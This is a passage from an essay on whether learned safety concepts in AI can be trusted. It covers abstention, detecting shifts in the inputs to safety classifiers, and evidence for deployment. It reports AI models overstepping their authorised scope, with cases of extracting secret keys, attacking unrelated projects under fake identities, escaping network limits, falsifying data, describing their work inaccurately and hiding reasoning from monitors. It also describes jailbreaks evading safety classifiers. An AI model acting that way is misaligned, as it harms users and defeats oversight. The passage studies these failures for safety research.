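Suppose the equipment can make only one in 1,024 of the burritos that people ordinarily make, and the AI picks among those in their usual proportions. Each of those burritos becomes 1,024 times as likely as it ordinarily is, so U is 10. If an ordinary burrito does a penny's worth of harm on average, the AI's burritos do at most £10.24 worth on average.

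The factor 2^U has the same role as W in the earlier bound on a classifier's miss rate, but the designers set the limit on U, and the AI has to stay within it.

Taylor's post lists several problems. Almost any new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways almost never produced, so a strict limit could leave the AI unable to act, and the measure doesn't distinguish safe departures from dangerous ones. A hundred independent burritos at one bit each also add up to 100 bits, so the bound on harm that depends on the whole batch, such as a message spread across it, grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. And one burrito might change the course of history for better or worse, so even b may have a very high expected cost.

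### Whether a good learner would be cautious anyway

Christiano thought developers could leave this caution to the learner. He assumed that they reward the AI according to a judge that can tell whether something really is a burrito. An AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then earn a high reward by making only things that fit that concept, so a capable learner should become cautious without being told to. Yudkowsky said he didn't understand this argument, and this led to his question about a judge that the AI can't fool.

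Even a perfect judge may not be enough. Suppose an ordinary burrito earns a reward of 1, while a new recipe earns 1.1 if it is safe and −100 if it is poisonous. If the AI correctly gives the new recipe a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous, its expected reward is

0.99 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 100 ≈ 0.09,

and the AI makes the ordinary burrito. If it wrongly puts the chance at one in 10,000, the expected reward is about 1.09, and it makes the new one. The learner is therefore cautious only if it can judge its own chance of error on an unfamiliar recipe. The deception probes that scored perfectly on familiar data and failed on new styles suggest that developers shouldn't count on that. A separate limit on unfamiliar recipes would help in exactly this case. Christiano also thought that techniques for identifying ambiguous cases could help to avoid mistakes, and he allowed that he and Yudkowsky might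 not really disagree here.

### The price of "I don't know"

An AI that learns from rewards may also have to make a fatal mistake before it can learn from it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. It argues that AI systems used in high-stakes settings should have a supervisor they can ask for help. A classifier can do this by abstaining, which means leaving a case undecided. The case then goes to a person, or the action is cancelled.

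The "knows what it knows" learning described earlier is a strict form of abstention. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, require the learner to meet two conditions, even if an opponent chooses the inputs:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth.
- The number of times it answers "I don't know" never exceeds a limit B(ε, δ), however long the run.

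The limit can be high even for simple problems. To learn a biased coin's chance of heads to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, the standard method asks

(1/2ε²) · ln(2/δ) ≈ 18,400

questions. Or suppose that a painting plan is acceptable if it meets every condition in some unknown part of a list of 40. A learner of this kind may need on the order of 2²⁰ questions, or about a million, to find out which conditions matter. At 440 checks a day, that would take six and a half years.

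A less demanding learner for the same problem rejects any plan it is unsure about. It makes at most 41 mistakes, all of them refusals of acceptable plans. This is a simple form of conservative concept, because the learner approves only plans that meet every condition shared by all the known good plans. But people have to notice and correct the needless refusals, and the list of conditions still has to include everything that matters. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this kind of requirement a major limitation of "knows what it knows" learning and study a version that relaxes it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*.

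Developers usually have a classifier abstain when some measure of its uncertainty passes a threshold. Suppose the car painter proposes 10,000 actions a day and the classifier abstains on 3 per cent of them. Yudkowsky's ten checkers can handle those 300 cases, because they can make 440 checks a day, though only 40 of those are detailed. Then the painter starts work in another country, where the garages and paints are different, and abstentions rise to 20 per cent. The checkers now receive 2,000 cases a day and leave 1,560 of them unchecked, so the backlog reaches 10,920 after a week.

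The developers can leave the unchecked actions blocked, which is safe but leaves much of the work undone. Or they can relax the threshold until the classifier abstains on only 4.4 per cent of actions, the most the checkers can review. The AI would then act on many of the cases the classifier is least sure about, just when the classifier has become less reliable.

A low abstention rate doesn't show that the remaining decisions are right. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, set their thresholds by the error rate among the cases the model does decide. They try thresholds on held-back labelled data, from strict to permissive, and stop when they can no longer be 90 per cent confident that this error rate is below a target. This guarantee holds for new cases from the same source. They say no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts in the data, so there they could only measure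 how often the method failed. With small language models and a target of 10 per cent, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data when they used their learned measure of uncertainty, and in 5 to 15 when they used a simpler measure, the probability of the model's most likely answer.

### Noticing that the inputs have changed

The painter's team would want to know about the new country before the backlog built up. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a way to detect such shifts without any new labels. The study used four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. The detector compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. If F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, it computes

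D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

and raises an alarm when D is larger than it normally gets on unchanged traffic. For example, if 90 per cent of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 40 per cent of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.5.

Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. Every stream eventually set off an alarm. In 86.8 per cent of cases, the alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change set off none. With the smaller window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. This was a fairly easy test, because most of the new prompts were harmful and they completely replaced the old ones. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, the detector caught the change four times out of five once the new prompts made up about 20 per cent of traffic. Another detector, which adds up small deviations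 over time, could detect a 4 per cent share, but took about 930 prompts to do so.

Harmless variety in prompts also sets off the alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and long conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent, so developers need to know what normal traffic looks like before they can detect anything abnormal.

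After an alarm, Leong's system uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose the car painter's developers have 99 labelled plans. For each plan, they give the correct label a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to it, and they take the 90th smallest score as a cut-off q. For a new plan, the set contains every label whose score is at most q. If the new plan comes from the same source as the 99, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time. The system abstains if the set is empty or contains both labels.

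With a cut-off of 0.6, a plan with a harm score of 0.5 gets both labels, so the system abstains. Replicating paint, with a harm score of 0.05, gets only "harmless" and passes. The 90 per cent figure is also an average over all plans. If 5 per cent of plans are harmful, a system that calls everything harmless is right 95 per cent of the time.

When the inputs shift, the guarantee no longer holds. The standard remedy is to give more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. Each weight is an estimate of Q(x)/P(x), the ratio from the earlier bound, which measures how much more common an input has become. Leong estimated this ratio from the classifiers' internal representations and measured coverage, the share of cases in which the set contained the correct label, against a target of 0.90.

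| Classifier | Before the shift | Reworded harmful prompts | The same, reweighted | Known jailbreak prompts | The same, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.910 | 0.395 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Text-Moderation | 0.880 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.890 | 0.175 | 0.190 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.915 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.690 | 0.765 |

People write jailbreak prompts to get round a model's safety training. All the shifted prompts counted as harmful, so a set covered the correct label only if it included "harmful". After rewording, Llama Guard's set did so for fewer than one prompt in five. Reweighting recovered much of the lost coverage for DeBERTa but hardly any for the other three. These figures exaggerate the effect of wording alone, because the labelled examples were all harmless and some of the "reworded" prompts were refusals by the model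 that did the rewording.

Reweighting failed because the internal representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for the estimator to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every labelled example as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, which amounts to no reweighting. Nothing in the system reported the failure. When Leong compressed the representations to 32 dimensions, coverage on jailbreak prompts rose to 0.885 for Llama Guard and 0.895 for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure whether this also restores coverage on reworded prompts, where the losses were greatest.

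Developers can also accept the shift and have the classifier abstain more often. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested this on models that classify images, and got coverage back to nearly 90 per cent, but only on the 47 to 74 per cent of inputs that the models still decided. At those rates, the car painter's classifier would abstain on 2,600 to 5,300 actions a day.

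Another possibility is to send people a random sample of cases, whatever the classifier's uncertainty, so that a shift can't flood the checkers. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that either returns a set of labels or asks for the right answer, and never finds out whether the sets it returned were correct. For T cases it asks about a share T^(−1/3), which for 10,000 cases is 4.6 per cent, or 464 questions. With 32 possible cut-offs to choose from, its expected coverage is at least the chosen target minus

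(2·√(ln 32) + 1) / T^(1/3) ≈ 0.22.

Across a million cases, the loss shrinks to about 0.05, and the system asks about only 1 per cent of them. The guarantee holds under any shift, including one an opponent planned in advance, but it does not hold against an opponent who reacts to what the system does, as a planner might. It also holds only on average, and the system can meet it by returning large sets of labels. On rewritten harmful prompts with 14 possible labels, one setting gave coverage of 0.72 with about three labels per set.

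### What counts as familiar

All these methods except random sampling rely on a measure of how familiar or uncertain a case is, which usually comes from a trained model. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that common detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some treat any input the classifier is unsure about as unfamiliar, although a classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Others measure distance in the classifier's own features, which it learned to separate the training categories, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. According to the paper, larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch.

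Saeed and colleagues left distance from the reference data out of their risk score because it was an unreliable sign of error. Some distant inputs were easy, while some questions that closely resembled the reference data got confident wrong answers.

The car painter's developers could have the same trouble. Suppose their measure compares plans by the amount of material, number of workers and hours of work. The familiar plan of touching up one car takes a litre of paint, one worker and two hours. Releasing replicating paint takes the same, so its distance from the familiar plan is zero. Wrapping 5,000 buses in pink film is harmless but much farther away. To trust the boundary, the developers have to know which differences the measure registers, so they still face part of the question they hoped to avoid. A commenter on Taylor's post made the same point by observing that most arrangements of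 atoms close to a good burrito would be toxic.

A planner makes this worse by searching inside the boundary for whatever works best. According to Arbital, anyone who relies on conservatism to stop a powerful AI needs a version without loopholes. One suggestion there is to treat a plan as exceptional if it is the only familiar-looking plan with some special property the search was looking for. But every plan the AI chooses has at least one special property, which is that the AI chose it.

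Even so, the narrow boundary is an improvement. A harm classifier catches replicating paint only if it has learned something that marks the paint as harmful, whereas a familiarity check can catch it through any difference it detects, such as an unknown supplier, an odd chemical formula or a coat that never dries. The familiarity check's errors also tend to be less harmful, because a needless refusal annoys someone who can report it, while a wrongly approved plan may do damage before anyone notices.

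Developers can also set some limits without a learned measure. They could let the painting AI order only from a list of commercial paints and use only brushes and spray guns. The AI might still misuse those, but self-replicating paint isn't on the list, so no classifier has to recognise it.

These limits, like Christiano's safety margins, suit painting cars better than curing cancer. The most valuable steps in curing cancer would be unfamiliar, so they would go to the checkers, who may not be able to judge them.

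## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

The car painter's developers now have test results, a few findings about the classifier's internals and limits on what the AI may do. They still have to decide whether this is enough to deploy it. AI companies face the same decision several times a year, and in 2026 they published a good deal about how they make it.

### What developers require

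OpenAI's main rule comes from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on risks of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a system at either level, and a Critical system also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. The rule is based on what a model can do, so a learned safety concept matters only as one possible safeguard.

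In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding requirement. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The proposal is based on the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

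The guidelines cover containment, monitoring and training methods that discourage cheating. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and block the run if the rate exceeds a set threshold. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to deployment inside or outside the company.

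Some of the procedure would suit the car painter well. In the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 reports that a colleague from outside the writing team would look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. The dissent report gives somebody a reason to look for a rival rule that others have missed.

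After a serious incident, researchers would also have to look for the root cause in the training process by removing or resampling parts of it. This comes close to requiring them to explain how a concept generalised, but only after the concept has failed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training". During research it relies heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it become more important. OpenAI will have more evidence about the model by then, but safety will also depend most on the learned concepts when a mistake can do the most damage.

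A proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman goes further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, says they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concentrate on monitorability, which is how reliably people or other AI systems can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability can stand in for understanding, because a monitor that can detect when a model oversteps doesn't need to know which rule the model follows. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

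In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic argues partly by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had shown no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible response to the "more options" argument, since a model with few new abilities has few new options. But the conclusion depends on the assessment of Fable 5 being right, and a model that is no more capable overall may still be better at some tasks.

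None of these requirements obliges a developer to explain which rule a model has learned before deploying it. The closest is OpenAI's commitment, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), not to let monitorability fall beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises. OpenAI doesn't state the limit, and a demonstration could consist entirely of behavioural tests.

### The evidence for releasing GPT-6 Astra

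On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model that works on its own for long periods needs a concept of authorised scope, meaning the actions that its instructions permit. People rarely spell out this scope. For example, someone who asks an assistant to fix a failing program doesn't add that the assistant mustn't use a colleague's password.

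OpenAI tested this concept in several ways and compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for the first three tests are from the highest reasoning setting.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol (per cent) | GPT-6 Astra (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from a second AI that reviews commands | 5 | 0 |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access barrier | 64 | 19 |
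| Attacked a planted service outside its assigned target | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Received a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |

These tests clearly show some generalisation. OpenAI built the first two after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. It also designed the planted-service test after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, and it didn't build training tasks to match.

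The coding figures come from 54,218 simulated tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used the key to read messages. If that rate of 0.063 per cent carried over to a system that handles a million tasks a day, the system would receive about 630 such flags daily. OpenAI warns that its internal traffic differs from what outside users will ask for.

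All five results are behavioural, although the judges of the coding tasks also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. This text is closer to the model's internals than its actions are, but it is still output. Chains of thought were also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading chains of thought, and it is looking into monitors that read activations. However, its published alignment case for Astra rests on actions and chains of thought.

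The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a different test of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. It gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects that had nothing to do with the exercise, for instance by contributing malicious code under a fake identity. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled the internet out more explicitly.

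According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks. In OpenAI's test with the planted service, Sol attacked more than half the time and Astra never did. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, though they appear to measure the same concept.

The two versions of the instructions work like Jayabahu's "ally" and "rival" trials. "Do nothing the user would object to" and "do nothing the instructions forbid" are different rules, but they give the same answer when the instructions are explicit. The jump from 0.4 to 12 per cent suggests that Astra follows something like the second rule. However, Astra left the planted service alone, even though OpenAI presents the restriction on it as unstated. Perhaps using the service resembled the kinds of cheating that OpenAI had penalised in training.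 Astra may also have attacked in the institute's exercises because it suspected they were simulations, a possibility the institute was still investigating.

The concept may not have been at fault. In a subset of runs especially likely to produce violations, Astra considered its scope in every chain of thought and often went ahead anyway. It often asked for permission, and sometimes continued after receiving only replies it had recognised as automated. So it may have misclassified the attacks as authorised, or it may have classified them correctly but not been motivated enough to stop. These explanations lead to different predictions about a real network, and we can't tell from the attack rates which is correct.

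Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. The control results would normally put the rate for runs of that kind below about 0.015 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of Apollo's samples that it might be in a test. If a model can tell tests from real use, clean tests can't put a limit on its rate of falsification in real use, however many are run. Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

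OpenAI released Astra because it did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, and added monitoring to all of its tool use. The comparison is a reasonable argument for release if customers would otherwise use Sol for the same work. It is weaker for work that only Astra can do, including the attacks that put it at the Critical level.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had meant to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

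In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint also reported that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting its work to the user.

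The model had also improved in one respect, becoming less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

Greater persistence could cause more violations even if the learned concept stayed exactly the same. Suppose an agent's concept of authorised scope wrongly accepts one in every 100 unauthorised ways round an obstacle, and the errors are independent. An agent that considers one such way and then gives up will overstep 1 per cent of the time. An agent that goes on to consider 20 of them will find at least one that its concept accepts with probability

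1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18.

This is optimisation pressure on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already observed that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Alternatively, the training that made the model persistent may have changed the concept itself, so that more actions now counted as authorised. In that case, programmers would need better training data. If the concept was unchanged but came under more pressure, they would instead need to lower the error rate or make the agent give up sooner. When OpenAI cancelled the release, it still had to investigate what had caused the regression.

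OpenAI didn't need to know the cause to make a good decision, because a visible failure is reason enough to hold a model back. Not knowing the cause would have mattered much more if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed, because a pass would have shown only that the model rarely overstepped on the kinds of task OpenAI had thought to include. GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's tests of scope, but the UK institute then found a setting in which it overstepped in 12 per cent of runs. If the institute had used only the explicit instructions, its estimate would have been 30 times lower.

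OpenAI encountered this problem when some employees were using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Christiano recommended this cycle of failure and correction, and it worked here because the failures were survivable.

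Outsiders can't say how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was, because OpenAI hasn't published its test results or the standard they failed to meet. A model that exceeds its scope more than its predecessor did can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it reported in the system card that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or the standard may have risen, given that OpenAI says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since July.

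### Medicines and aircraft

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they work. Medicines regulators will license a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under European aviation guidance on machine learning, applicants should define the domain in which a system will operate and provide evidence that it generalises within that domain. If society accepts such evidence where lives are at stake, it seems unfair to demand more from the makers of a safety classifier.

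These precedents show that it can sometimes be acceptable to rely on something without understanding it. They are better examples than Barak's corporations because an outside regulator examines the evidence and can refuse approval. For AI, by contrast, OpenAI has proposed vetoes that its own executives would hold.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that a drug trial samples the people who will take the drug, while tests of a safety concept can't sample the plans of a planner that doesn't exist yet. This is largely right, though trials aren't fully representative either. They often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses. They are also too small to reveal rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of missing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000.

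Regulators cope with these gaps by restricting who may take a drug and by monitoring its effects after they license it. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib in 2004, five years after its US approval, because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. People suffered because the system was slow, but the harm came one patient at a time and Merck could stop selling the drug, whereas nobody could recall paint that was already replicating across a continent.

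The other reply is that a drug, unlike an AI planner, does not search for gaps in its testing. It acts in later patients as it did in the trial's patients. Antibiotics come closest to an exception. They kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so years of use select for the infections that the drug can't cure. A trial from before resistance spread is then a poor guide, and doctors have to keep testing new strains. Evolution finds these gaps blindly and over years, but a planner could search through thousands of plans in an afternoon.

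In aviation, safety depends heavily on limiting a system to a defined domain. Suppose engineers approve a camera that recognises runways in clear daylight. Fog may confuse it, but fog isn't selected to exploit the camera's errors, and the pilot can switch the camera off when fog appears. The car painter's developers could define a similar domain for commercial paints, brushes and spray guns. This is much harder for a general-purpose agent. OpenAI and the UK institute both tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity tasks. A domain defined as "difficult cybersecurity tasks" would have included both settings, even though the model behaved very differently in them.

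### Matching the evidence to the risk

The comparison suggests that the evidence a team needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could undo it, how much the inputs will change, and how hard a planner will search for effective plans. The table below combines the arguments so far, and no developer or regulator uses it. Its requirements for understanding are based on the ladder from finding a concept inside a model to bounding its errors.

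| Harm from a mistake | Reversible? | Expected shift | Optimisation pressure | What the team needs before it deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Small | Weak | A good result on held-back cases, with no understanding of the rule |
| Small | Yes | Large | Weak | Tests on whole kinds of input left out of training, then human checks of a random sample in use |
| Moderate | Yes, if people act quickly | Large | Strong | The same tests, human checks of the planner's current proposals, and monitoring that can stop the system in time |
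| Severe | No | Small | Weak | A large trial within a stated domain, hard limits that keep the system inside it, and abstention elsewhere |
| Severe | No | Large | Weak | Evidence that the verdict depends on the intended concept, and a record of correct predictions on new kinds of input; until then, a person approves each action |
| Severe | No | Large | Strong | An error bound that holds while a planner searches for errors; until then, nothing severe may depend on the concept |

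The table has no row for strong pressure with a small shift, because a planner that searches hard will usually find unfamiliar plans.

A car painter that can only choose between commercial paints belongs near the top of the table, since the worst it can do is spoil some cars. If it can design its own paint, it belongs in the last row. Nobody has an error bound of that kind for a system of that size, so the developers would have to prevent it from designing paint.

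An agent like GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to place. Most of its mistakes in ordinary office and coding work would be moderate and reversible if somebody noticed them soon enough. Mint gives an idea of how soon that might be. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got past its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That response is fast enough for an unwanted chatbot query, but probably too slow for malicious code that other people's computers download automatically. Deploying a model with Critical cyber capability therefore requires the evidence in the lower rows wherever the model can reach such targets.

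Yudkowsky would probably object that developers must fill in the shift and pressure columns with their own estimates before they have run the system. He expects them to underestimate both when an AI gains capability. A system that belongs in the moderate row today could move to the last row after an upgrade without anyone noticing. He might also reject an error bound that came without insight into how the AI thinks.

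Christiano's side of the original argument suggests, by contrast, that the last row asks for too much. That row treats the concept as fixed while the planner searches for its errors, whereas in his scheme people would keep retraining it on the planner's latest proposals. If that worked, a team could deploy under strong pressure with no separate bound on the classifier, as long as no single mistake was fatal. Given his more recent views, he might now defend the last row for broadly superhuman systems. But he thinks existing methods will probably keep working until systems reach that level, so he would presumably allow some deployments that the table rules out.
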